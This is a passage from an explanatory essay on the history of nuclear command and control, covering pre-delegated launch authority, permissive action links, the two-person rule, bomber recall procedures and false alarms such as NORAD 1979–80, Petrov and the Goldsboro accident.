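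Less is known about the period after that. Burr found no record of whether President Nixon altered the instructions. Research by Bruce Blair of the Brookings Institution indicates that pre-delegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources who said some elements of it still existed.

### How far down did the authority go?

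Eisenhower wanted to limit how many commanders held the authority to use nuclear weapons. At a meeting in June 1958, he said that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he expected only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. The 1957 authorisation allowed delegation down to the commanders of numbered field armies, fleets and air forces where necessary, but in December 1958 Eisenhower insisted that nobody pass the authority to someone like the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe without his specific approval.

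Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans for McNamara and later leaked the Pentagon Papers, thought that authority had been delegated further than this. His memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) describes what he learned in the Pacific around 1960. Radio contact between Washington and the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii failed for part of most days, as did contact between Hawaii and the forces further west. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded in the Pacific, had Eisenhower's authority to use nuclear weapons when he could not reach Washington. According to Ellsberg, Felt had given his own subordinates similar authority for when they could not reach him.

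Felt reasoned that if a president needs to delegate because the line to Hawaii might fail, an admiral has the same reason to delegate when the line to his fleet might fail. That argument applies at each level of command down to the people who hold the weapons, so any limit has to come from an explicit rule that somebody enforces.

In a 1977 press report, *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, Ellsberg also described a major at Kunsan, South Korea, who had 12 planes in 1960, each carrying a 1.1-megaton bomb. The major thought he could order them to attack targets in Russia and China. The account of Felt's subordinates rests largely on Ellsberg's word, but he spoke publicly about Eisenhower's delegation two decades before the documents came out, and he was right.

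It is unclear whether the major thought he had the right to send the planes or just the means. An officer may have legal authority but be unable to carry out a needed strike, perhaps because he lacks the code for a lock, which results in a missed action. He may also be physically able to carry out a strike that he has no authority to launch. Eisenhower's instructions dealt with authority and would not have physically stopped a crew that already had a usable bomb. Coded locks became the technical solution to that problem only in the 1960s.

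### The case for and against

Pre-delegation addresses a real weakness. If only one person can order retaliation, an enemy might escape it by killing that person or cutting the telephone lines, which makes a surprise attack more tempting. In a May 1957 memo, *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, State Department officials Smith and Bowie advised their Secretary to accept delegation to the Strategic Air Command for cases where an attack cut off the President.

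A line of succession addresses the same weakness without giving launch authority to generals, but it works only if a successor survives and people agree on who it is, and neither is certain. According to notes of Johnson's briefing in March 1964, when the vice-presidency was vacant, McNamara would hold that authority if nobody could reach the President, although by law the Speaker of the House of Representatives came next. The Soviet Union later tried another approach with Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if the country's leaders were dead.

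Guaranteed retaliation is useful almost entirely before an attack, when the prospect of it may deter the enemy. Once the missiles have landed, retaliation might destroy some of the enemy's remaining forces, but it can't save the people who have already died. An enemy can be deterred only by something it knows about or suspects, yet the government kept the retaliation instructions among its deepest secrets, a problem that supporters of the deterrence argument seem not to have faced. One reason for the secrecy was that John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, feared that allies who found out would restrict the use of nuclear weapons from their territory or even expel American forces. Soviet planners may well have assumed that some such arrangement existed, and that suspicion might have been enough to deter them. But in that case a vague public statement would have had the same effect, and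 Johnson's public denial worked against that effect.

Opponents worried about accidents, misreadings and the loss of civilian control. An officer cut off from Washington has less information than the President would, and may have minutes to interpret a flash on the horizon. He may also be about to lose his own forces, which gives him a reason to read the evidence as an attack. Eisenhower dealt with these risks largely by trusting his commanders not to exceed their orders. He edited the wording himself and sent a deputy defence secretary to make sure that they were of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the orders. None exceeded them, but none ever faced the situation that the orders covered.

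### Is the real question when to delegate?

Narang thinks every state's leaders eventually give others the ability to use its nuclear weapons, so he sorts states by when this happens, regardless of who holds formal authority. The United States did it in peacetime for much of its Cold War force. Submarine crews could fire without contact with Washington, and bomber crews on airborne alert carried usable weapons. He expects Pakistan and North Korea to do it early in a crisis because they doubt their communications would survive for long. Israel and South Africa planned to reveal or test a weapon midway through a losing war to bring in outside help, which might have required handing one to a few people at most. China waits longest, perhaps until after it has suffered a nuclear attack, and so accepts some risk that its weapons never fire.

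The worst of these moments is probably early in a crisis. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, gives three reasons. Assembling weapons and moving them out of storage can look like preparation for an attack, which gives the other side a reason to strike first. Officers gain influence over nuclear decisions while politicians are trying to calm things down. And control passes from the centre to lower commanders as uncertainty spreads, so someone is more likely to misread the other side. He believes Russia would move warheads from storage to its forces early in a crisis, so an opponent could raise the risk of nuclear use by getting close to a Russian red line without crossing it.

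Narang sees the same danger but notes that it may also discourage an Indian invasion of Pakistan. If Pakistan gives brigadiers in the field control of its short-range missiles, India may face ten red lines instead of one, and cannot know where each lies. A state that delegates early to strengthen deterrence accepts a risk of unauthorised or mistaken use, much as Eisenhower did.

The evidence for Arceneaux's claim is mostly reasoning about incentives, because there has been no nuclear use to study. The effect of early delegation is also hard to separate from its causes, because states that plan to delegate early tend to face a much stronger enemy, and their crises would be dangerous under any arrangement. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and a state can partly avoid it by delegating in peacetime or very late. But peacetime delegation gives more people control of usable weapons every day,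 and late delegation makes it more likely that an attack destroys the chain of command before authority is delegated.

### Can written conditions hold a commander back?

Eisenhower's instructions contain two kinds of conditions. Some limit what the commander may do, such as which targets he may hit. He can obey those limits even if he has completely misunderstood the situation, so they cap the damage from a mistake. The others require that a major attack is under way and that there is no time to ask permission. The commander decides whether these conditions hold, so if he is wrong, he will sincerely believe that he is following orders.

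Lay's analysis of the 1958 draft shows how much was left to judgement. The draft defined an attack as a major hostile assault that posed an immediate and vital threat, but it gave as an example a single submerged submarine trying to enter a major American port. Commanders could assume that an unidentified attacking submarine or aircraft was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether, in a Middle Eastern conflict, the attacker might belong to a country in the region. He also noticed that the draft allowed "defence" against all elements of an attacking force, including those on Soviet territory. With long-range weapons, such defence could amount to retaliation under the looser rules for defence. Redactions make it hard to tell how far the final text met these objections.

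A commander can test whether he has lost contact by trying to call, which makes that condition seem firmer. But under the Atlantic orders, lost contact also allowed him to assume that an attack had occurred. One broken link could therefore satisfy two conditions that were supposed to check each other, which is the common-cause problem from the previous section. If contact failed for harmless reasons once a day, as Ellsberg's account of the Pacific suggests, and a surprise attack came once in 50 years, only about one outage in 18,000 would be due to an attack. Requiring the commander to try every other channel would greatly improve those odds, unless the channels all failed together. The orders also referred to a procedure for authenticating an attack, but most of it is withheld from the published copy. Eisenhower insisted that a commander must know "in fact" that an attack had taken place.

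Recall was another condition that depended on more than the written instructions. Ellsberg told The Real News that once an authenticated order to execute the war plan had gone out, there was no order to stop. The Atlantic instructions of about 1959 required commanders to warn crews of a possible recall. Both accounts can be true, because warning crews of a recall does not create a working procedure for calling them back.

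The best evidence on how commanders treated their authority comes from air defence, and it is mixed. In 1958, after the *New York Times* picked up Partridge's remarks, it emerged that he had been told to stop discussing the subject. He had disregarded the instruction because its wording left him unsure whether it applied to his command. The incident concerned only talking to reporters, but it shows a senior officer resolving an ambiguity in favour of the permission he already had.

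General John Gerhart did the opposite during the Cuban missile crisis. The rules for the Florida area allowed only conventional explosives against aircraft from Cuba. Gerhart, who by then ran North American air defence, thought nuclear weapons would be essential if Soviet bombers came, and he had standing authority to use them. He asked the Joint Chiefs whether the Florida rules overrode that authority. They told him not to use nuclear weapons there unless a pattern of actions elsewhere indicated an attack.

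Gerhart also pointed out that most of his Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft missile units had no conventional warheads. A general in the Pentagon's war room had to ask whether this was true, and learned that 34 sites had two conventional warheads each. The battalion on its way to Florida had conventional warheads on all 72 of its missiles, but elsewhere an order to stay non-nuclear would have left most batteries with almost nothing to fire. The Joint Chiefs could withdraw the authority with a single message, but they could not supply the missing warheads that way. Gerhart could ask them only because the line was still working.

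## How did locks and procedures add control, and what did they cost?

Until the mid-1950s, American nuclear weapons were kept in two parts. Civilians from the Atomic Energy Commission held the nuclear core, the armed forces held the rest of the bomb, and a crew would assemble them only when preparing for war. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, says this gave absolute control against everything except deliberate human action. Even a rogue unit would have had to get the core from its civilian custodian first.

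Newer designs sealed the core inside the weapon, which made better use of scarce nuclear material. This also meant that a crew with one of these weapons had a complete bomb, and only guards, rules and the crew's own discipline could prevent unauthorised use.

### Bombs on allied runways

The danger seemed greatest in Europe, where the United States had placed nuclear weapons with several NATO allies. By law, the weapons had to stay in American possession, but members of Congress who toured the bases in late 1960 found some bombs aboard allied aircraft waiting on the runway. At a secret hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, said that American control had amounted to "just a token custody". He feared espionage, sabotage and a "Colonel's Revolt" in which officers of an unstable ally seized the weapons. Shortly before the hearing, gunmen in France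 had fired on President de Gaulle's car and narrowly missed him.

Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist who went on the tour as an adviser, proposed an electronic device with a master control held by Americans. Engineers at Sandia, the weapons laboratory where Stevens worked, had already invented a coded switch for demolition charges. Safety sensors in bombs and missiles could detect the conditions of a real flight, but demolition charges never fly, so they needed another sign that someone intended to use them. Agnew saw that the same switch could keep a weapon unusable until the United States sent a code.

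According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and Bundy halted deliveries to the allies until plans for such locks were under way. Kennedy had decided to resume deliveries by 1 May 1962, when officials briefed the committee at the White House (1962).

### The 1962 order

On 6 June 1962, Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those that American troops would fire themselves (White House, *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, 1962). In an accompanying memo, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, estimated the cost of five options. The narrowest, at $2.9 million, covered only the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert. Kennedy chose the widest, which would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

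Wiesner listed four things a lock might be for, each technically harder than the one before.

| Aim | Wiesner's view of the available locks |
|---|---|
| Stop one deranged person | Existing measures already did this in part, and locks would probably be decisive |
| Meet legal and political requirements for American control | Outside his review |
| Stop American or allied forces using weapons without authority in a crisis or battle | Locks would certainly deter it |
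| Keep weapons unusable after an organised group or foreign power seized them | Not fully possible without further development |

Bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electro-mechanical lock that needed a set number, while some weapons that could not easily take one would get simple combination locks as a stopgap. Wiesner admitted that the hardware had shortcomings. He wanted future weapons to have an electronic lock built in from the start, so that the option of using one would always exist. In March 1963, the U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work top priority, but in 1974 the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, found that various short-range weapons still had no such lock.

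Locks reduce unauthorised action after guards and fences have failed, but they don't protect against a mistaken order. Stevens thinks nobody can put a meaningful probability on how well locks work, because that depends on who is attacking and how. The Pentagon can set a numerical limit for accidents, but no comparable figure exists for a determined thief or a mutinous unit.

### Would the locks disarm the people who needed the weapons?

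At the September 1962 hearing, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and soon to command NATO's forces, accepted locks on weapons that foreign troops might get hold of. For weapons in purely American hands, he warned that a hurried device could leave the troops "disarmed in effect". If a nuclear explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the numbers for the locks, or if communications failed, American soldiers would have weapons they could not fire. He had some reason to worry, because Holifield's group had found one base that depended on commercial telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris.

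Wiesner had already answered part of this objection in his memo. If troops need an order before they fire, they need a channel to receive it, and the same channel can carry the number that opens the lock. On that reasoning, the lock hardly adds to the dependence on communications.

His answer works only if every use requires a fresh order. Eisenhower's advance instructions were still in force, and a lock whose number was in Washington would have stopped commanders from acting on them when they could not reach the President. Lemnitzer's objection therefore makes more sense than it first appears, if one accepts the case for pre-delegation. Giving the numbers to senior commanders in Europe would have answered much of that objection, and Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold them.

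Even the committee that had pushed for locks thought Kennedy's order went too far. Holifield saw no need for locks on weapons aboard American ships, where they might cause delay, and his committee wanted to try them on a few systems before equipping them all. He complained that Kennedy's advisers were too concerned about treating one ally differently from another. But their concern was reasonable, because allies would have taken locks that applied only to them as a sign that Washington did not trust them.

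The armed forces also disliked how the locks were introduced. Engineers first called the device a "prescribed action link", but the services insisted on "permissive action link". In Europe, the locks' batteries and chargers became unreliable, and Sandia sent engineers to fix them. Some officers felt that civilians had forced poor equipment on them, and serving and retired officers still raised this with Stevens long afterwards.

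The financial cost was small for a nuclear programme. In a war, however, a missing code would have left front-line troops without their defence, and the people behind them might have suffered too. Everyone, including the Soviet Union, would have benefited from fewer unauthorised launches.

### Releasing the codes early

Wiesner assured Kennedy that, if necessary, the President could release the numbers for the locks to the American custodians in the field, which would return the weapons to the same readiness and control as before the locks were added.

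This reassurance also shows how control of a locked force becomes delegated to the custodian. Once he has the number, the lock no longer stops him from using the weapon or giving the number to someone else. The President may still have the sole right to order the weapon's use, but that rule now depends on the custodian's obedience, as it did in 1960.

A president would be most tempted to release the codes when an attack on the command posts looked imminent. By then, troops may be frightened and warnings may be contradictory, so more people would be able to fire the weapons just when they are more likely to misuse them. Suppose 500 custodians each have a one in 100,000 chance of firing without orders during a crisis. Releasing all the codes creates about a one in 200 chance that at least one of them does. Releasing codes to only 20 custodians lowers that chance to about one in 5,000. Limiting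 the release this way requires different codes for different weapons, which Wiesner recognised would complicate communications during a war.

Releasing a code is also much easier than taking it back. Airmen have to visit the launch sites to change the codes on today's Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based type. Air & Space Forces Magazine says this can take up to 20 hours and requires extra guards. A president who releases codes during a false alarm could therefore be left with an effectively unlocked force for some time after the alarm ends.

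The War on the Rocks article describes a similar problem with plans for limited nuclear strikes. American safeguards are mainly designed to prevent nuclear use before the President first authorises it, so the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after the first strike. The President would then have less control over the weapons than at the start, while trying to stop the war from spreading. In Narang's terms, a lock lets leaders choose when to delegate, provided they can still communicate with the people who need the code.

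### Eight zeros

Minuteman crews may once have had their code at all times. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) postponed deciding whether to fit locks to the missile until a feasibility report was ready. What happened afterwards is disputed.

Bruce Blair joined the Air Force in 1972 and, according to the National Park Service, served as a launch officer for ten Minuteman missiles. He later campaigned for the abolition of nuclear weapons. Blair (2015) says the missiles did have a code before 1977, but it was eight zeros. All the crews knew it, and their checklist included making sure the equipment was set to it before a launch. The usual explanation is that the Strategic Air Command feared a secret code would not reach the crews in a war. Lemnitzer had the same worry.

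When the House Armed Services Committee asked about the reports, the Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros had never enabled a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair says the Air Force told Congress that crews in the 1970s had needed a code from outside, but did not mention that the arrangement changed in 1977.

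Blair's evidence is good but not conclusive. A 1973 manual told crews to keep the code setting at zeros "under normal conditions", which might refer only to idle equipment, but he found no step in the launch checklist for entering anything else. He also quotes the Strategic Air Command's own history for 1977, which describes removing the enabling code from the launch control centres and having higher command send it with the launch order instead.

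If that quotation is accurate, the crews that the code was supposed to stop had it on the premises until 1977, so a long random number would have given no more protection than zeros. The Air Force's denial, at least as Nextgov reports it, concerns the zeros and does not settle who had the code. Today, the National Security Agency and U.S. Strategic Command supply the codes, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

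### Two people, one of them asleep

The *two-person rule* requires two qualified people to be present whenever anyone is near nuclear weapons or their controls, so that each can watch the other. It reduces unauthorised action by one person, and unlike a coded lock it works without a message from outside. It does not stop two people who agree to break the rules. It also gives little protection against a mistaken order, because both people check the same message and find it genuine.

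The two-person rule can cause a missed action if one of the two is ill, dead or unwilling. In everyday use, it takes two people to do work that one could do, and it means long shifts for crews. Blair says that missile crews had always slept on duty in breach of the rule, and that the Air Force ignored the practice.

According to Blair, cost was also behind the 1977 change. The Strategic Air Command wanted fewer Minuteman crews. The remaining crews would have to work more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one of the two crew members sleep during a shift. It then needed another way to stop the one who was awake from acting alone. Blair quotes the command's official history, which gives this as the reason for moving the code out of the launch centre.

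The Air Force thus used a new safeguard to make up for relaxing an old one. This resembles the overcompensation that Sagan warned of, except that the Air Force made the trade deliberately. It was probably a good trade, because if crews were already sleeping, the Air Force gave up a check that often wasn't happening and gained one that worked whether or not anyone was awake.

### Why submarines went without

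American missile submarines had no coded locks until the late 1990s. The Navy mainly argued that a submarine launch is complicated and needs many people, so one or two rogues could not carry it out. In the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide*, Admiral Holland defended this view against critics who, he thought, trusted mechanical locks more than personnel selection and training.

A submarine crew that needs a code to launch its weapons depends on communications to receive it, but crews were already supposed to wait for an order. Holland (1988) described the principle that no strategic weapon could be used without a positive command, so a failure of communications made the weapon ineffective. A coded lock would change little for a crew that followed its orders. It mattered for a crew that might disobey them, or that had decided after a long silence that its country had been destroyed.

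In 1992, a committee led by the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick reviewed the safeguards on American nuclear weapons. It had to assess both how well they prevented unauthorised use and how reliably real orders would be carried out, according to NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026). Much of the report is still secret, but there is strong evidence that the Pentagon carried out the committee's recommendation for coded control on submarines.

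Mel Lyman, a retired Navy captain, writes in the Naval Submarine League's *Crimson Tide* that since 1 October 1997, crews have needed information from outside the submarine to unlock part of the launch system. He does not call this a permissive action link (PAL), because it locks a component the crew needs rather than the individual missiles. The designers had to avoid delaying a launch, lengthening the launch order or making the missiles less reliable. Crews do the extra step while other preparations continue.

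He insists that fear of a rogue crew was not the reason, and that the committee rejected that fear as unfounded. With the Cold War over, the Navy could accept slightly lower readiness in return for a lower risk of war. The captain also gained a second, separately prepared confirmation that the order was real, which helps prevent one kind of mistaken action, in which a loyal crew obeys a forged or garbled message.

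Britain, by contrast, decided against coded locks. In the 1960s, the government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, wanted "ironclad" control over British nuclear weapons. The Royal Navy replied that it would be "invidious" to suggest its officers might defy clear orders, according to the World Socialist Web Site's (2007) account of a BBC investigation. The government shelved the plans, and the air force's bombs never got coded locks either.

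The BBC reported another reason besides professional pride, a deliberate policy of letting submarines fire if the government in London no longer existed. Each captain carries sealed orders from the prime minister for that situation. Acton (2007) relays a veteran planner's list of possible orders, which includes retaliating, sailing to Australia and using one's own judgement. He had also heard senior naval figures suggest that a captain might use his own judgement even if the orders told him to retaliate.

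The Ministry of Defence defended its safeguards after the broadcast (AFP, *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report*, 2007). Britain's choice makes more sense for a country with a few submarines and a capital that one attack could destroy. It makes missed action less likely after such an attack by accepting a higher risk of unauthorised action at all times. People in other countries share that risk, although they had no say in the decision to give British officers the trust they asked for.

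### Strong links and weak links

Coded locks are meant to stop people from using a weapon without authorization. A crash or a fire could still, in principle, send electricity to the wrong place inside the weapon, so Sandia developed separate protection against accidents.

A *strong link* is a barrier designed to stay closed through a crash, a fire or a stray current, and to open only on a signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A *weak link* is a part that the weapon needs in order to fire, designed to fail early in an accident. The weak link should fail while the strong link is still holding, so that the weapon can no longer fire by the time heat or impact breaks the barrier. Neither should interfere with normal use. Engineers therefore need to know which part will fail first, but that is easier than making a barrier that survives everything.

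This fail-safe design reduces accidental detonation, a form of unauthorised action. But it raises the risk of a missed action, because every added part can fail when someone needs the weapon. If a warhead had two strong links that each opened correctly 999 times in 1,000, about one warhead in 500 would fail because of its safety parts. Sandia Lab News' *Stronglinks* quotes a manager who calls safety without loss of reliability "our challenge". Much of the added work is in the factory, where people assemble and test the parts by hand.

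In 1961, before strong links, the designers already wanted a weapon to stay safe when components failed or people made mistakes. They had trouble persuading the weapons' users. When Sandia began adding flight sensors to warheads around 1959, engineers nicknamed them "goofproofers". Stevens heard that the Air Force told a Sandia manager it had no "goof off" personnel.

Accident protection and coded locks also need different timing. The last safety barrier should open as late as possible, preferably when the weapon is irrevocably on its way, while a coded lock should open as soon as a valid order arrives so that the weapon is ready. Sandia therefore kept the two kinds of device separate, but that did not settle when each should open. Ageing F-4 fighters on alert in Europe, for example, could not send the safety signal to one type of bomb during flight. Stevens wanted ground crews to send it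 when they entered the lock code. The Air Force instead chose an arrangement that left the bombs on alert without one of their two safety features.

### Bombers that could turn back

Another approach was to separate the part of the action that crews could undo from the part they could not. In 1958, the Air Force's chief of staff worried that a surprise attack would destroy the bombers on the ground because of poor early warning, slow decisions and the lack of authority to launch them. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, he proposed letting the alert force take off on a warning, with an assurance that it would not go on to its targets without a further order. The Air Force called this "Fail Safe", but officials had renamed it "Positive Control" by the time of the discussion recorded in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion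 at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council*.

Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* described a procedure in which crews would fly towards a turning point that varied with each mission. They had to go home unless a coded order to continue had reached them by then, and they had to check any such order. Time expected commanders to know long before the turning point whether the attack was real.

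The threshold formula shows why this was attractive. If a warning is 10% likely to be real, an attack on the Soviet Union would be unjustifiable. But if a needless take-off is only a fiftieth as bad as losing the bombers on the ground, the threshold for taking off is about 2%, so the crews should take off. The procedure gives the gate a "hold" option. It reduces the risk of a missed action because the bombers survive, and the risk of a mistaken one because leaders no longer have to decide before the enemy's weapons land.

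Turning back by default made the system fail-safe, because bombers that received no radio order would return home. It could also have caused a missed action if an attack had destroyed the transmitters while the crews were in the air. The system depended on the crews' obedience, because it was a procedure and not a physical lock on the bombs.

Much of the burden fell on aircrews, who flew dangerous missions and had to stay constantly ready. On Soviet radar, a large take-off might also have looked like the start of an attack. From September to December 1958, a test called Head Start went further and kept nuclear-armed B-52s in the air continuously on a route from Maine over Canada and Greenland, according to the National Security Archive. Crews received frequent radio messages and would head for combat only if they received a different one. Bombers already in the air could survive an attack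 that came without warning, but every extra flight with nuclear weapons aboard added to the risk of a crash.

Missiles later took over much of the bombers' role, and a missile cannot turn back. The nearest equivalent to recalling one would be a device that lets its owner destroy it in flight. The Kirkpatrick committee's experts studied such devices for all American nuclear weapons. The devices could destroy a missile launched by mistake, but an enemy who learned how to trigger them could stop a real retaliation. NTI found little public information about what the committee recommended or whether the Pentagon acted on it.

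## What do nuclear false alarms and accidents show about the two failures?

Anyone who orders a missile launch on warning has only minutes to judge whether the warning is true, and many warnings have been false. Nuclear weapons have also been in accidents, and crews have at least once lost contact with a whole squadron of missiles. The table covers six of the better-documented cases.

| Incident | Signal or fault | Time available | What stopped it | Failure that threatened |
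|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldsboro, 1961 | A bomber broke up and released two hydrogen bombs | The length of the fall, with nobody able to step in | One switch still on "safe" | Unauthorised action, by accident |
| NORAD, November 1979 | Test data showed a mass attack | About 30 minutes for land-based missiles, less for submarine ones | Satellites and radars showed no launches | Mistaken action |
| NORAD, June 1980 | A faulty chip produced false missile counts | The same | Sensors showed nothing, and the counts made no sense | Mistaken action |
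| Petrov, 1983 | Soviet satellites reported five missiles | Under half an hour | An officer reported a false alarm | Mistaken action |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | A research rocket looked like a missile on Russian radar | Probably about ten minutes | The rocket flew away from Russia | Mistaken action |
| F.E. Warren, 2010 | Crews lost contact with 50 missiles | No order was pending | Contact returned, and other ways to launch remained | Missed action |

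### False attacks on American screens

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes the American warning system. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radars track the missile itself. When the data look odd, duty officers at four command posts hold a "missile display conference" by telephone. If the threat seems possible, a "threat assessment conference" brings in more senior people and starts protective steps, such as getting aircraft ready to escape. A "missile attack conference" would include the President, but nobody had ever called one when the report was written.

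On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses warnings of attack, displayed a mass attack that included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. The data came from a test scenario. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown described what followed in a report to President Carter, which White House aide William Odom forwarded with his memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at other command posts noticed things that did not fit a real attack. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. In less than six minutes, officers on a conference call judged the warning false. By then NORAD had launched fighters, and the President's emergency command aircraft had taken off without him.

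Newspapers blamed the incident on somebody loading the wrong training tape, and it is still known for that. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because the simulated attack was part of a software test and nobody could explain why it moved into the live display. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, General Hartinger, reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

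Accounts also differ on how far the reaction went. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns on nuclear risks, writes that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. According to a later posting by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the people involved, but he also wanted to reassure the President.

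The alarms of June 1980 are better understood. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that its lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip failed, and twos began to replace some of the zeros at random. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

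Staff at NORAD saw nothing unusual because their own screens received the data by another route, and they had no display of what they were sending to everyone else. Hart and Goldwater list three clues that revealed the error: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers. The alert still lasted about half an hour.

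Engineers then added a software check. On 6 June, while NORAD was running the same configuration to find the fault, the false numbers returned. The check missed them, and the bomber crews started their engines again. Brown wrote to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) that he considered the situation "very serious".

### How a false alarm can cause a missed action

Brown also wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms did not lead people to ignore a real warning. Hart and Goldwater similarly asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had arrived just before it. The controllers were good at recognising bad data, but the senators noticed "an air of confusion" afterwards. If an attack had come then, the controllers might still have been looking for a broken computer.

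One of the repairs involved the same trade-off. Before June 1980, the Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any indication of attack. Afterwards, according to a Pentagon talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), the command would not raise its readiness until NORAD expressed enough confidence in the warning or data arrived directly from the sensors. Waiting for confirmation prevents needless alerts, but it uses up some of the few minutes bombers would have to escape a submarine-launched missile.

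The original rule was easier to defend than it looks, because starting an engine, like the Positive Control take-offs, is reversible and needs much less evidence than a launch. Hart and Goldwater called the alert prudent, but their argument leaves out how it might look to the Soviets. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers who saw an American alert might start their own and set off a chain reaction, a defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

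Other repairs avoided this drawback because they improved the evidence without making the gate stricter. NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled an attack warning, and gave its staff a display of what they were sending. It also built a separate $16 million site for testing software, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a review by Congress's auditors.

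### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

In 1983, relations between the superpowers were much worse. A secret 1990 American review concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations on a "hair trigger" in 1983, according to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). On 1 September of that year, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner.

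Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds triggered the alarm. In interviews years later, he said that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and that he did not trust the new system. He also admitted he had not been sure.

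People still dispute how much Petrov's decision mattered. His job was to assess the warning and pass it on, and several people above him would have had to act before any missile was launched. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations responded to an award for Petrov by saying that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch decision required confirmation from several sources, including ground radars. His admirers answer that the radars could not detect a missile until it came over the horizon, many minutes after launch, and that frightened leaders might not have waited that long.

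Petrov probably kept the warning from going further by reporting it as a false alarm, but if he had confirmed the warning, the radars would probably have exposed the error. The claim that he saved the world assumes that every later check would have failed, and nobody has produced evidence for that. Much of the story also rests on his own memory, without the Soviet records that might confirm it.

In the 1995 case, evidence went missing in a simpler way. Norway had told Russia that it would launch a research rocket, but the message apparently never reached the radar crews. According to the Arms Control Association, the rocket looked to them like the start of an American attack on 25 January, and President Boris Yeltsin said it had led him to activate his mobile nuclear command system. Within minutes, the radar track showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

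Yeltsin's statement is the main evidence that the alarm reached him. It doesn't show that he was close to ordering a launch, since the system he activated also let him consult his military chiefs. Relations with Washington were good at the time, and a single missile made little sense as an attack. But officers had a reason to take it seriously, because a single missile exploding high above Russia could have been meant to blind its radars before a larger strike.

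### The bomb at Goldsboro

Nobody had the chance to use judgement in the accident at Goldsboro, North Carolina. On 24 January 1961, a B-52 on airborne alert broke up in flight with two hydrogen bombs aboard, of about four megatons each. The breakup pulled out a safety pin that the crew were supposed to pull from inside the cockpit. One bomb then went through almost the same steps as it would in a deliberate drop. Its parachute opened, its timers ran, and it generated a firing signal on landing. A switch that the crew had left on "safe" kept that signal from setting off a nuclear explosion.

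*The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes an internal film in which weapons engineers at the Sandia laboratory say that some people could say the bomb worked exactly as designed, and others that every switch but one had operated. The engineers add that switches of this type had operated by accident in some 30 other incidents.

The bomb had four safety mechanisms. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, found that one of them had no effect in the air and that the break-up had defeated two more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). This was a common-cause failure, because a single crash removed protections that were supposed to back each other up. Even the last switch was not independent of the crash. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014)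 reports that when the other bomb hit the ground, the impact turned its switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts that a detonation required. That bomb was further from exploding because its parachute had not opened.

Less than three years before the crash, a briefing officer had told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation "approaches zero". But a 1959 Sandia study argued that absolute safety was impossible if weapons had to be ready for use, and that the designers were "playing percentages". It also raised the danger that somebody might mistake an accident for the start of a war, which later worried McNamara.

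The Air Force kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air for seven more years, until after another crash, this one in Greenland, in 1968 (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). Strong and weak links, which protect against accidents, were introduced only after these flights had ended.

### Fifty missiles out of contact

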